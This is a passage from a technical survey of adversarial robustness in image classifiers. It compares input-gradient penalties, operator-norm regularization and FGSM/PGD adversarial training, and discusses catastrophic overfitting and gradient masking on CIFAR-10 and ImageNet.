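$$\epsilon\,\sigma(-m)\,\|w\|_1.$$

This is the L1 weight penalty multiplied by the probability the model gives the wrong class. In the earlier example, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and a margin of 1.5, that probability is 0.182, so the penalty is $0.25 \times 0.182 \times 3.5 \approx 0.160$. Adding it to the clean loss of 0.201 gives 0.361, whereas the exact adversarial loss is 0.429.

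| Margin before the attack | Added by the attack (exact) | Input-gradient penalty | L1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 0.227 | 0.160 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | 0.875 |

The weight account is thus a special case of the gradient account, in which the probability factor is close to 1. On other examples, that factor shrinks the penalty, much as the exact adversarial loss does.

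The penalty still underestimates the attack because it uses the slope at the clean input, and the logistic loss gets steeper as the attack lowers the margin. The wrong class has probability 0.182 before the attack and 0.349 after it, so the penalty pulls the weights towards zero only about half as strongly as true adversarial training does. The error grows with the attack budget. At $\epsilon = 0.025$ the penalty is 0.0160 and the exact increase in loss is 0.0165, while at $\epsilon = 1$ they are 0.64 and 1.93. In logistic regression the penalty always underestimates the increase, but in a deep network the slope can rise or fall between the clean input and the attacked one, so the error can go either way.

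### When a small gradient is enough

A standard bound limits the error of the linear approximation if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $K r$, with both measured in the L2 norm. Integrating along the path shows that the approximation is off by at most $K r^2/2$. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses this argument to justify its linearized attack. Halving the budget halves the penalty term but cuts this bound to a quarter. For images, however, the bound is loose. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the input an L2 distance of 1.74, so the bound is informative only if $K$ is small.

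Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turned the same idea into a condition for robustness. Let $\ell(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which is negative when the prediction is right. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the most by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear approximation within the budget. No attack within the budget can then succeed if

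$$-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon) \ge \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. A small gradient helps only if the model also separates the classes by a good distance and stays close to linear. Scaling down all the scores therefore makes no difference here either. (In practice they could only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so the condition gave them a heuristic check rather than a guarantee.)

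This is why researchers were suspicious of defences built on small gradients. One such defence, defensive distillation, trains a network on the softened outputs of another network. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that on two of their three datasets the distilled network's gradients were so close to zero that FGSM usually left the images unchanged. But FGSM examples made for other networks easily fooled the distilled one, so its near-zero gradients at the clean images had not made it any more robust.

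### How to compute the penalty

Training with a gradient penalty requires knowing how each weight affects the input gradient. The usual method is double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in the early 1990s to help networks do better on new data. The first pass of backpropagation computes the input gradient. The second goes back through the calculations that produced it to find the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight.

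Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM training roughly tripled it. Penalizing curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, takes more computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, put it at about four times that of ordinary training.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivative by measuring the slope from two loss values. They compute the gradient direction $d = g/\|g\|_2$, hold it fixed, take a small step $h$ along it, and use

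$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x + h d) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

Computing this term takes only two ordinary passes of backpropagation, and on CIFAR-10 networks it ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. They squared the norm because they modelled a slightly different attacker, who may make a perturbation of any size $r$ but has $r^2/(2c)$ subtracted from the gain, for some constant $c$. To first order, this attacker's net gain is $r\|g\|_* - r^2/(2c)$, which is largest at $r = c\|g\|_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{c}{2}\|g\|_*^2$.

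For maximum-norm attacks, they replace $d$ with $\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. The second point is then an FGSM example with a tiny budget. With their step of $h = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10, each pixel value moves by about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of 8/255. So in practice, this penalty differs from FGSM training mainly in how far from the clean image the loss is measured.

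### Tests on small networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran an early test of the penalty as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network with a squared L2 gradient penalty on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in varied fonts (notMNIST). For comparison, they trained the same network with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The penalized networks did well on FGSM examples made for other networks. In some cases they did slightly worse than the FGSM-trained networks at budgets up to 0.3, but they generally did better at larger budgets. They were much weaker against FGSM examples made for themselves, and those examples also fooled every other network.

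In some respects their results count against the gradient account. The FGSM-trained networks had input gradients about as large as those of undefended networks, and different images fooled the two kinds of defended network. Combining both defences on SVHN worked better than either alone. But a perturbation budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, and there is little reason to expect a first-order approximation to hold at that size. They also chose the penalty strength by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a penalty tuned for direct attacks would work.

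They also argued that the penalized networks fail in more sensible ways. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits altered by a different attack, which changes selected pixels until the network gives a chosen wrong answer. For MNIST, people gave that answer 16.4% of the time when the attack had targeted a penalized network and 2.0% when it had targeted an undefended one. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

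Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence at much smaller budgets. They trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using different methods at different strengths, including L1 and L2 gradient penalties, training on single-step attacks under the matching norms, and PGD training. They then attacked each network using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

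At matching strengths, the gradient penalties and the corresponding attack-based methods produced nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Across all the networks, the average size of the input gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, however it was trained. Networks trained with PGD followed the same curves, even though PGD uses many steps. These results strongly support the gradient account, though they come from budgets where one would expect it to work best.

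The L1 and L2 penalties were also nearly interchangeable in these tests, once their strengths were rescaled for the number of pixels. This may not hold for every kind of attack. *TaFD* (2026) applies the first-order expansion to an attacker who can only shift an image's colours, and so exploits only the part of the gradient along those shifts. Reducing that part can leave the rest of the gradient large, so making a model more robust to one kind of attack may make it less robust to the other.

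### Image size and the input gradient

The gradient account also predicts an effect of image size. In a linear model with the usual starting weights, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. A deep network has many paths from each pixel to the output, but the initialization scales down the weights along each path by just enough to compensate. The L2 norm stays the same as $d$ grows.

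To see whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. The L1 norm of the input gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so it roughly doubled each time the side length doubled. The networks became more vulnerable, but their clean accuracy didn't change. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but by then the training had begun to reduce clean accuracy.

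*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* relies on the linear approximation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) later supported this approximation for untrained networks by proving that, in random convolutional networks, the gradient of the output probably changes little within a small ball around the input.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that the gap was wider for larger images. A gradient penalty acts only on training images, so it can shrink gradients there and still leave them large on other images.

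### Larger budgets and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman compared their finite-difference penalty with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at two budgets. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that doesn't use gradients, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates. The penalty is on the squared L1 norm, and $\lambda$ is its strength.

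| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training. That is fair at 2/255, where the network trained with the stronger penalty comes within two points of the best PGD-trained network. At 8/255 it is almost 13 points behind, though its clean accuracy is higher and it trained in less than half the time.

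They also trained with a squared L2 penalty on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training took 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended network. They used a lenient measure of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 it was only 4.1%. They didn't have the computing time to run standard PGD training on ImageNet, so these figures have no adversarial training baseline. For several years, the evidence suggested that gradient penalties worked against small perturbations but fell well short against larger ones.

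Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, showed that much of this shortfall disappears with a different kind of network. They used a Swin Transformer, an image model that relates patches of the image to one another, and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. They trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on

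$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$, the usual budget for ImageNet. The constant $s = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Relative to the loss, this penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the first-order derivation prescribes for that budget. The training used ordinary images with standard augmentations such as cropping and mixing, and no adversarial examples.

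| Swin Transformer on ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD training, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training, using the best ImageNet recipe available at the time. The gap is under half a point at 1/255 and widens as the perturbation budget grows, as a first-order account predicts, though it may be small at 1/255 partly because the PGD network was trained for 4/255. The gap stayed below ten points in tests up to 32/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A training batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with PGD and 0.75 with ordinary training.

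Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the result, since AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Doubling the number of steps in its other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples made for the PGD-trained network were less effective against the penalized network than examples made for it, which would be surprising if the penalized network's gradients were misleading.

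The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it first appears because the PGD baseline is weak. With a budget of 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher. Li and colleagues got 48.2% from PGD training of the same type of network, with better clean accuracy than either of these networks. The penalty's robust accuracy is 82% of that figure.

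### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum. Earlier work had mostly used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Swin Transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape but is smooth. To isolate the effect, they made copies of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using ReLU, GELU and another smooth function, SiLU. They let each copy adjust briefly, then trained it for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD.

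| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing the activation function raised the penalized network's robust accuracy by about 23 points and the PGD-trained network's by one or two. The penalized ReLU network failed to learn the task under a penalty of this strength, reaching a clean accuracy of only 16.94%, so its result isn't a case of a network that classifies well with small gradients but is still vulnerable.

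The likely reason is that a ReLU unit's slope is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). While no unit switches, the network's scores are exactly linear in the input. Double backpropagation computes how the weights affect the slopes of that linear piece, but not which units a weight update will switch, and every switch makes the input gradient jump. An update that should lower the penalty may therefore raise it. With GELU or SiLU, the slopes change gradually, so the computed derivative better predicts the update's effect. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) had a related problem with a penalty that includes the curvature of a classifier's scores. That curvature is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the paper switched to GELU to keep the term active.

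Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used them successfully in ReLU networks, but against attacks about a third the size of those in the ImageNet tests. Finlay and Oberman also used ReLU networks, with a finite-difference penalty that compares the loss at two points and so includes the effect of any ReLU that switches on or off between them. Optimization also matters. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse unless they used an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and started with a very low learning rate.

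More smoothness doesn't always help. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained CIFAR networks with a family of activation functions whose maximum second derivative, or sharpest bend, they could adjust. Robust accuracy peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. SiLU, which belongs to this family, is smoother than that, with a value of only 0.5. They ran each setting once and didn't test gradient penalties, so the best value for a penalty could be different.

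### What remains after matching the gradients

Adversarial training greatly reduces input gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average L1 norm of 3,892 for an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Within the robust network, the norm averaged 11 on images where an attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. Adversarial training can also change the gradient in ways that weight decay doesn't. In two-layer networks trained on two CIFAR classes, Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrated the input gradient on fewer pixels, raising a sparsity score from about 0.12 to 0.20, while weight decay left the score at about 0.12.

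The penalty and PGD training also produce almost identical average gradient norms and curvature at the clean images. In the Swin experiments, both reduced the average L2 norm of the input gradient from 28.7 to 0.31. The average largest curvature of the loss fell from about a million to 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD. Yet one network was 4.5 points more robust than the other, so these averages do not fully explain robustness.

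Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the penalized and PGD-trained networks by following the loss from each clean image towards its attacked version. Very close to the clean image, the penalized network had the lower loss. Further away, the gradient and curvature of its loss grew faster, and its loss ended up higher. They suggest that the penalty overfits to the clean images, the only points where it is applied. When they briefly fine-tuned the PGD-trained network with the penalty applied at attacked images instead, its robust accuracy rose slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%.

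*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different penalty, which estimates a network's most sensitive directions from its weights. On MNIST, networks trained with this penalty are about as robust as PGD-trained networks to small perturbations, but less robust to large ones.

The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. In robust networks, the gradient tends to be largest along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, with no explicit penalty on their size, and reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than 60% of the PGD result. They don't report how large this network's gradients were, so the alignment may have worked partly by shrinking them.

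The first-order derivation describes FGSM training most directly, but in practice FGSM training behaves differently from the gradient penalty. Shortly before FGSM training collapsed on the same Swin Transformer, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalty. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalized network trained for all 100 epochs without collapsing. The two methods make the same weight updates to first order, so the collapse must come from the terms that the approximation leaves out.

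## The case that adversarial training does more than either penalty

An input-gradient penalty uses the slope of the loss only at the clean image, so it can miss changes that an attack finds by recomputing the slope at every step. According to the third account, adversarial training works because it also controls the network's response in the rest of the region the attacker can reach. The main evidence is the sudden collapse of FGSM training and a theorem about what PGD training penalizes.

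### What one gradient can miss

A network with ten classes computes ten scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of these scores at a given image, with one row per class and one column per pixel value (10 by 3,072 for CIFAR-10). A small perturbation $\delta$ to the image changes the scores by about $J\delta$.

The input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, $g = J^\top u$. Under cross-entropy, the weight $u_k$ is the probability of class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct class. A wrong class with a tiny probability therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if a small change to the image would raise its score a lot.

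Suppose a model with two inputs and three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.80 and the others 0.19 and 0.01. The first input affects only the second class's score, with slope 1, and the second input affects only the third class's score, with slope 5. The loss gradient is $(0.19, 0.05)$, which points mostly along the first input. An L2-bounded attacker must move 1.49 units along the gradient to change the prediction, but only 0.88 along the second input. With a budget of 0.9, a single gradient step fails. An attack that recomputes the gradient and takes a full-length step each time turns towards the second input and succeeds on the sixth step. The worst perturbation within this budget raises the loss by about 0.64, while the first-order penalty is 0.18. The scores are exactly linear in the inputs, so the penalty's error comes entirely from the softmax.

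The operator norm of the Jacobian measures sensitivity without these probability weights:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q.$$

The operator norm of $J$ is the largest change in the scores, measured in norm $q$, that a perturbation of size 1 in norm $p$ can cause in the linearized network. If both norms are L2, it equals the largest singular value of $J$. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, its singular vectors. In the example, the largest singular value is 5, while a step along the gradient changes the scores by only 1.60 times its length. If both norms are the maximum norm, the operator norm is the largest L1 norm of any row. A model with a single score has only one row, so its operator norm is the dual norm of that score's gradient. The operator norm therefore matters as a separate quantity only with several classes.

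### PGD training as an operator-norm penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that a form of PGD training is equivalent to adding the operator norm to the training loss. The norm is "data-dependent" because it is computed at each training image.

The proof compares two procedures. The power method finds the most sensitive direction of a matrix by repetition. It multiplies a trial direction $v$ by $J$, rescales the result, multiplies that by $J^\top$, and rescales again to get a better $v$. PGD does much the same with a network. A forward pass computes how far the perturbation has moved the scores, and a backward pass turns that change into a new direction for the perturbation. The two procedures produce identical updates under these conditions:

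- The whole region within the attacker's budget lies in one cell of a ReLU network, meaning that no unit switches on or off anywhere in it. The Jacobian is then constant.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step discards the previous position and puts the perturbation at the edge of the budget, in the newest direction.
- The attack maximizes $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_q$, where $f$ gives the scores, and training adds a multiple of this quantity to the clean loss. Both $p$ and $q$ must be 1, 2 or infinity (the maximum norm).

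Standard PGD training meets none of these conditions exactly, because it uses cross-entropy, takes small steps and crosses many cell boundaries. The first condition also restricts the theorem to a single cell, where the scores are exactly linear. The result therefore identifies a better first-order penalty than the input gradient but does not account for curvature. Computing the operator norm exactly is intractable for some pairs of norms, so the theorem equates two iterative procedures rather than two exact maxima.

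Roth and colleagues then tested whether the match holds at a realistic budget. They trained a seven-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 in four ways, tuning the penalties so that clean accuracy was roughly equal to that of PGD training. The attacks had an L2 budget of 1.75, large enough to fool the ordinarily trained network on almost every image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values of the Jacobian | Robustness to PGD |
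|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | large | low |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.6% | much smaller | high |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value | 84.6% | slightly smaller still | as high as with PGD |
| Penalty on each layer's largest singular value | 80.4% | almost as in ordinary training | no clear gain |

The last row is evidence against the weight-penalty account. The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on the largest singular value of the Jacobian, so shrinking every layer far enough must shrink the Jacobian. But the bound is loose. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* points out that it is exact only if the most sensitive directions of successive layers line up, which they generally don't. In this experiment, the layer penalty reduced clean accuracy by 13 points and barely improved robustness.

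Roth and colleagues also measured how far the network's last hidden layer departs from its linear approximation as the input moves away from the clean image. The error was much larger in ordinary networks than in those trained with PGD or the Jacobian penalty, where it stayed negligible up to about the training budget, even in adversarial directions, and then grew. Training with either method also enlarged the cells around test images but not those around random noise images.

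Adversarial training thus makes the linear approximation more accurate near the data. This partly explains why first-order theories, which rely on that approximation, describe the trained networks so well. The Jacobian penalty had the same effect, which is less surprising given that Roth and colleagues' preferred version penalizes $\|f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\|_2^2$, the actual change in the scores at a distance $\epsilon$, and so is close to adversarial training.

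### Is one backward pass enough?

Roth and colleagues also conclude that input-gradient penalties and single-step training can't in general protect a network against iterative attacks. Both rely on one backward pass, starting from the combination of scores that the loss determines, but finding the most sensitive direction usually takes several passes. In all their trained networks, PGD perturbations lined up closely with the leading singular vectors, as they should if this explanation is right.

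The conclusion looks too strong given that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with smooth activations using a gradient penalty and got 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training. A single gradient should miss more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10. The argument also doesn't explain why the penalty's success depended so much on the activation function.

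Part of the answer may be that the perturbation that changes the scores most isn't always the one most likely to change the prediction. For example, raising every score by the same amount changes no prediction, however large the increase. Such changes don't affect the input gradient, because the entries of $u$ sum to zero, but they do contribute to the operator norm. Roth and colleagues' argument is better read as a reason why one gradient can fail than as a proof that it must. Their argument is consistent with the remaining gap between the penalty and PGD training, but so is curvature, and the ImageNet experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

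### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest evidence that curvature matters comes from FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free* (2020). They trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, varying the starting point and step size of the FGSM attack, and tested each network against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

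| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
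| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. The collapse happens within a couple of epochs. Unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, it affects the training images too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a similar network through the collapse. The sequence was as follows:

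1. For the first 20 or so epochs, the input gradient barely changed within the budget. FGSM found nearly the worst perturbation, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The network became robust to both attacks.
2. Around epoch 23, the gradient began to change sharply over short distances. The FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer pointed the same way.
3. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the FGSM images had stopped being difficult. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.
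4. Training continued on these easy images. Since it never used the points where PGD succeeds, nothing in the loss pushed the network to become robust again.

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so the network could learn to resist only perturbations of that size. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to change pixels by smaller amounts. A random start produces such changes during training, which would explain why it helps.

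Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel's final change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The network reached 50.64% under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so intermediate values aren't necessary. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. If the attack starts from a uniformly random point, takes a step of size $\alpha$ and clips the result to the budget, the expected L2 length of the perturbation is at most

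$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 10/255$, this is about the length of an FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that shorter step, and no randomness, reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. (They stopped both runs early.)

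The random start moves the problem to larger budgets but doesn't remove it. In their experiments, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255.

### A single filter that bends the loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a small network with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, a ReLU and an output layer. A filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image. They trained this network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255, and it collapsed around the sixth epoch.

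One of the four filters had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Such filters detect edges and strongly amplify pixel-level noise. From then on its direction stayed the same, but its weights grew much larger, as did the output weights attached to it. The other three filters did not grow in this way. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the average cosine between the gradients at the clean image and at a random point within the budget rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. (A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

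The filter has this effect because of the ReLU that follows it. On a clean image, the filter's output is negative at most positions, so the units there are off and contribute nothing to the gradient. Adding a little random noise turns nearly half of them on. If one filter dominates and all its output weights have the same size, the cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{\text{units on in both images}}{\sqrt{\text{units on in the clean image} \times \text{units on in the noisy image}}}.$$

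If 2 of 100 units are on in the clean image and 50 are on in the noisy one, the cosine is at most 0.2. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, which leaves out most of the units that a perturbation would switch on.

This doesn't happen at the start of training, when the weights are random. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that at that point, networks of this type with many filters and many image patches have a cosine of at least 0.5 for any budget, and close to 1 for small budgets. In a ResNet-18, the cosine started at 0.85.

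The result bears on the first-layer question because the filters are the only weights in this network that multiply the pixels. Robustness vanished as some first-layer weights became large, which fits the finding that a penalty on first-layer weights can stop FGSM training from collapsing. But the filter's size, direction and offset all mattered, since a large filter whose units don't switch leaves the gradient unchanged. The output weights grew too. The formula in *Low-Rank Householder Expansions* for deep ReLU networks has the same structure. Switching off one unit subtracts the product of two vectors from the Jacobian, the unit's effect on the scores and its sensitivity to the input, so both matter. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

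### Aligning gradients instead of shrinking them

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the change in the gradient's direction:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random point within the budget. Multiplying both gradients by any positive number leaves this penalty unchanged, so it doesn't reward small gradients. It needs double backpropagation and makes FGSM training about three times slower.

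They compared it with two other penalties, each added to FGSM training. One is the squared L2 norm of the input gradient. The other is a curvature penalty, the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image. The table gives average accuracy under PGD over five runs, without early stopping. Each network was trained and tested with the same perturbation budget.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
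|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with input-gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with curvature penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, with little difference between them. At 16/255, the input-gradient penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while GradAlign and the curvature penalty gave consistent results. So at large budgets, the gradient must be small at the clean image and also stay nearly the same across the perturbation region. Roth and colleagues found that the gradient does stay nearly the same across this region in PGD-trained networks.

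Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so this failure isn't unique to FGSM. But GradAlign scores below ten-step PGD at both budgets, by 2.5 and 4.4 points.

The collapse also depends on the data. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while FGSM with a random start collapsed at 6/255, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

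### Gradient masking

A collapsed network is an example of gradient masking, because the gradient at the clean image no longer leads to the adversarial examples within the budget. FGSM tests only one perturbed point for each image, so accuracy under it is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. That limit can be almost useless, since accuracy was 86.7% under FGSM but zero under PGD.

Input gradients can also be small when a model isn't robust. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor $u$, which approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class, a condition known as a saturated softmax. The logistic regression used earlier, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and a margin of 1.5, has an input gradient with an L1 norm of 0.64. Multiplying the weights and offset by 20 raises the margin to 30 and lowers that norm to about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. The input-gradient penalty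 is then almost zero, but the decision boundary hasn't moved, and a change of 0.43 in each input still flips the prediction.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it still works on this model as long as the computer can represent such small values. If the model is more confident, the entries round to exactly zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged, as it did with defensive distillation. Taking the gradient of the difference between two scores, instead of the cross-entropy, avoids this problem.

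PGD can also overestimate robustness. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, used FGSM with a random start to train small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. At a budget of 4/255, the networks had 58% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 2% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs at many random nearby points. The same training produced no sign of gradient masking on CIFAR-10, where SPSA was the weaker attack, with 58% accuracy against 52% under PGD.

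No single attack can rule out masking, but several checks together make it much less likely:

- **Many steps and restarts.** PGD should run from several random starting points until more steps no longer lower accuracy. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of steps from 10 to 500, and accuracy dropped sharply for two of the defences under comparison.
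- **Gradient-free attacks.** If SPSA or Square Attack beats PGD, the gradients are misleading. Adversarial examples made for another network are a weaker test, because they may fail to transfer for unrelated reasons.
- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. With a maximum-norm budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so a network that still does well is defeating the attack rather than resisting it.
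- **Comparison between attacks.** An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and accuracy under attack should not approach clean accuracy at a budget where other networks fail.

For small networks, exact verification can determine whether robustness is real. Wong and colleagues used it on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 and proved that a network trained by FGSM with a random start was robust on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, even though accuracy under FGSM can't prove it.

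Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their own networks for the same reason. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with only a random start. The drops were similar, so masking doesn't explain GradAlign's advantage.

### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Recent one-step methods come close to PGD training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained each three times with the same ResNet-18 architecture and no extra data. The one-step methods include NuAT, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, and ELLE, which penalizes departures from local linearity. These are some of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results at the usual budget.

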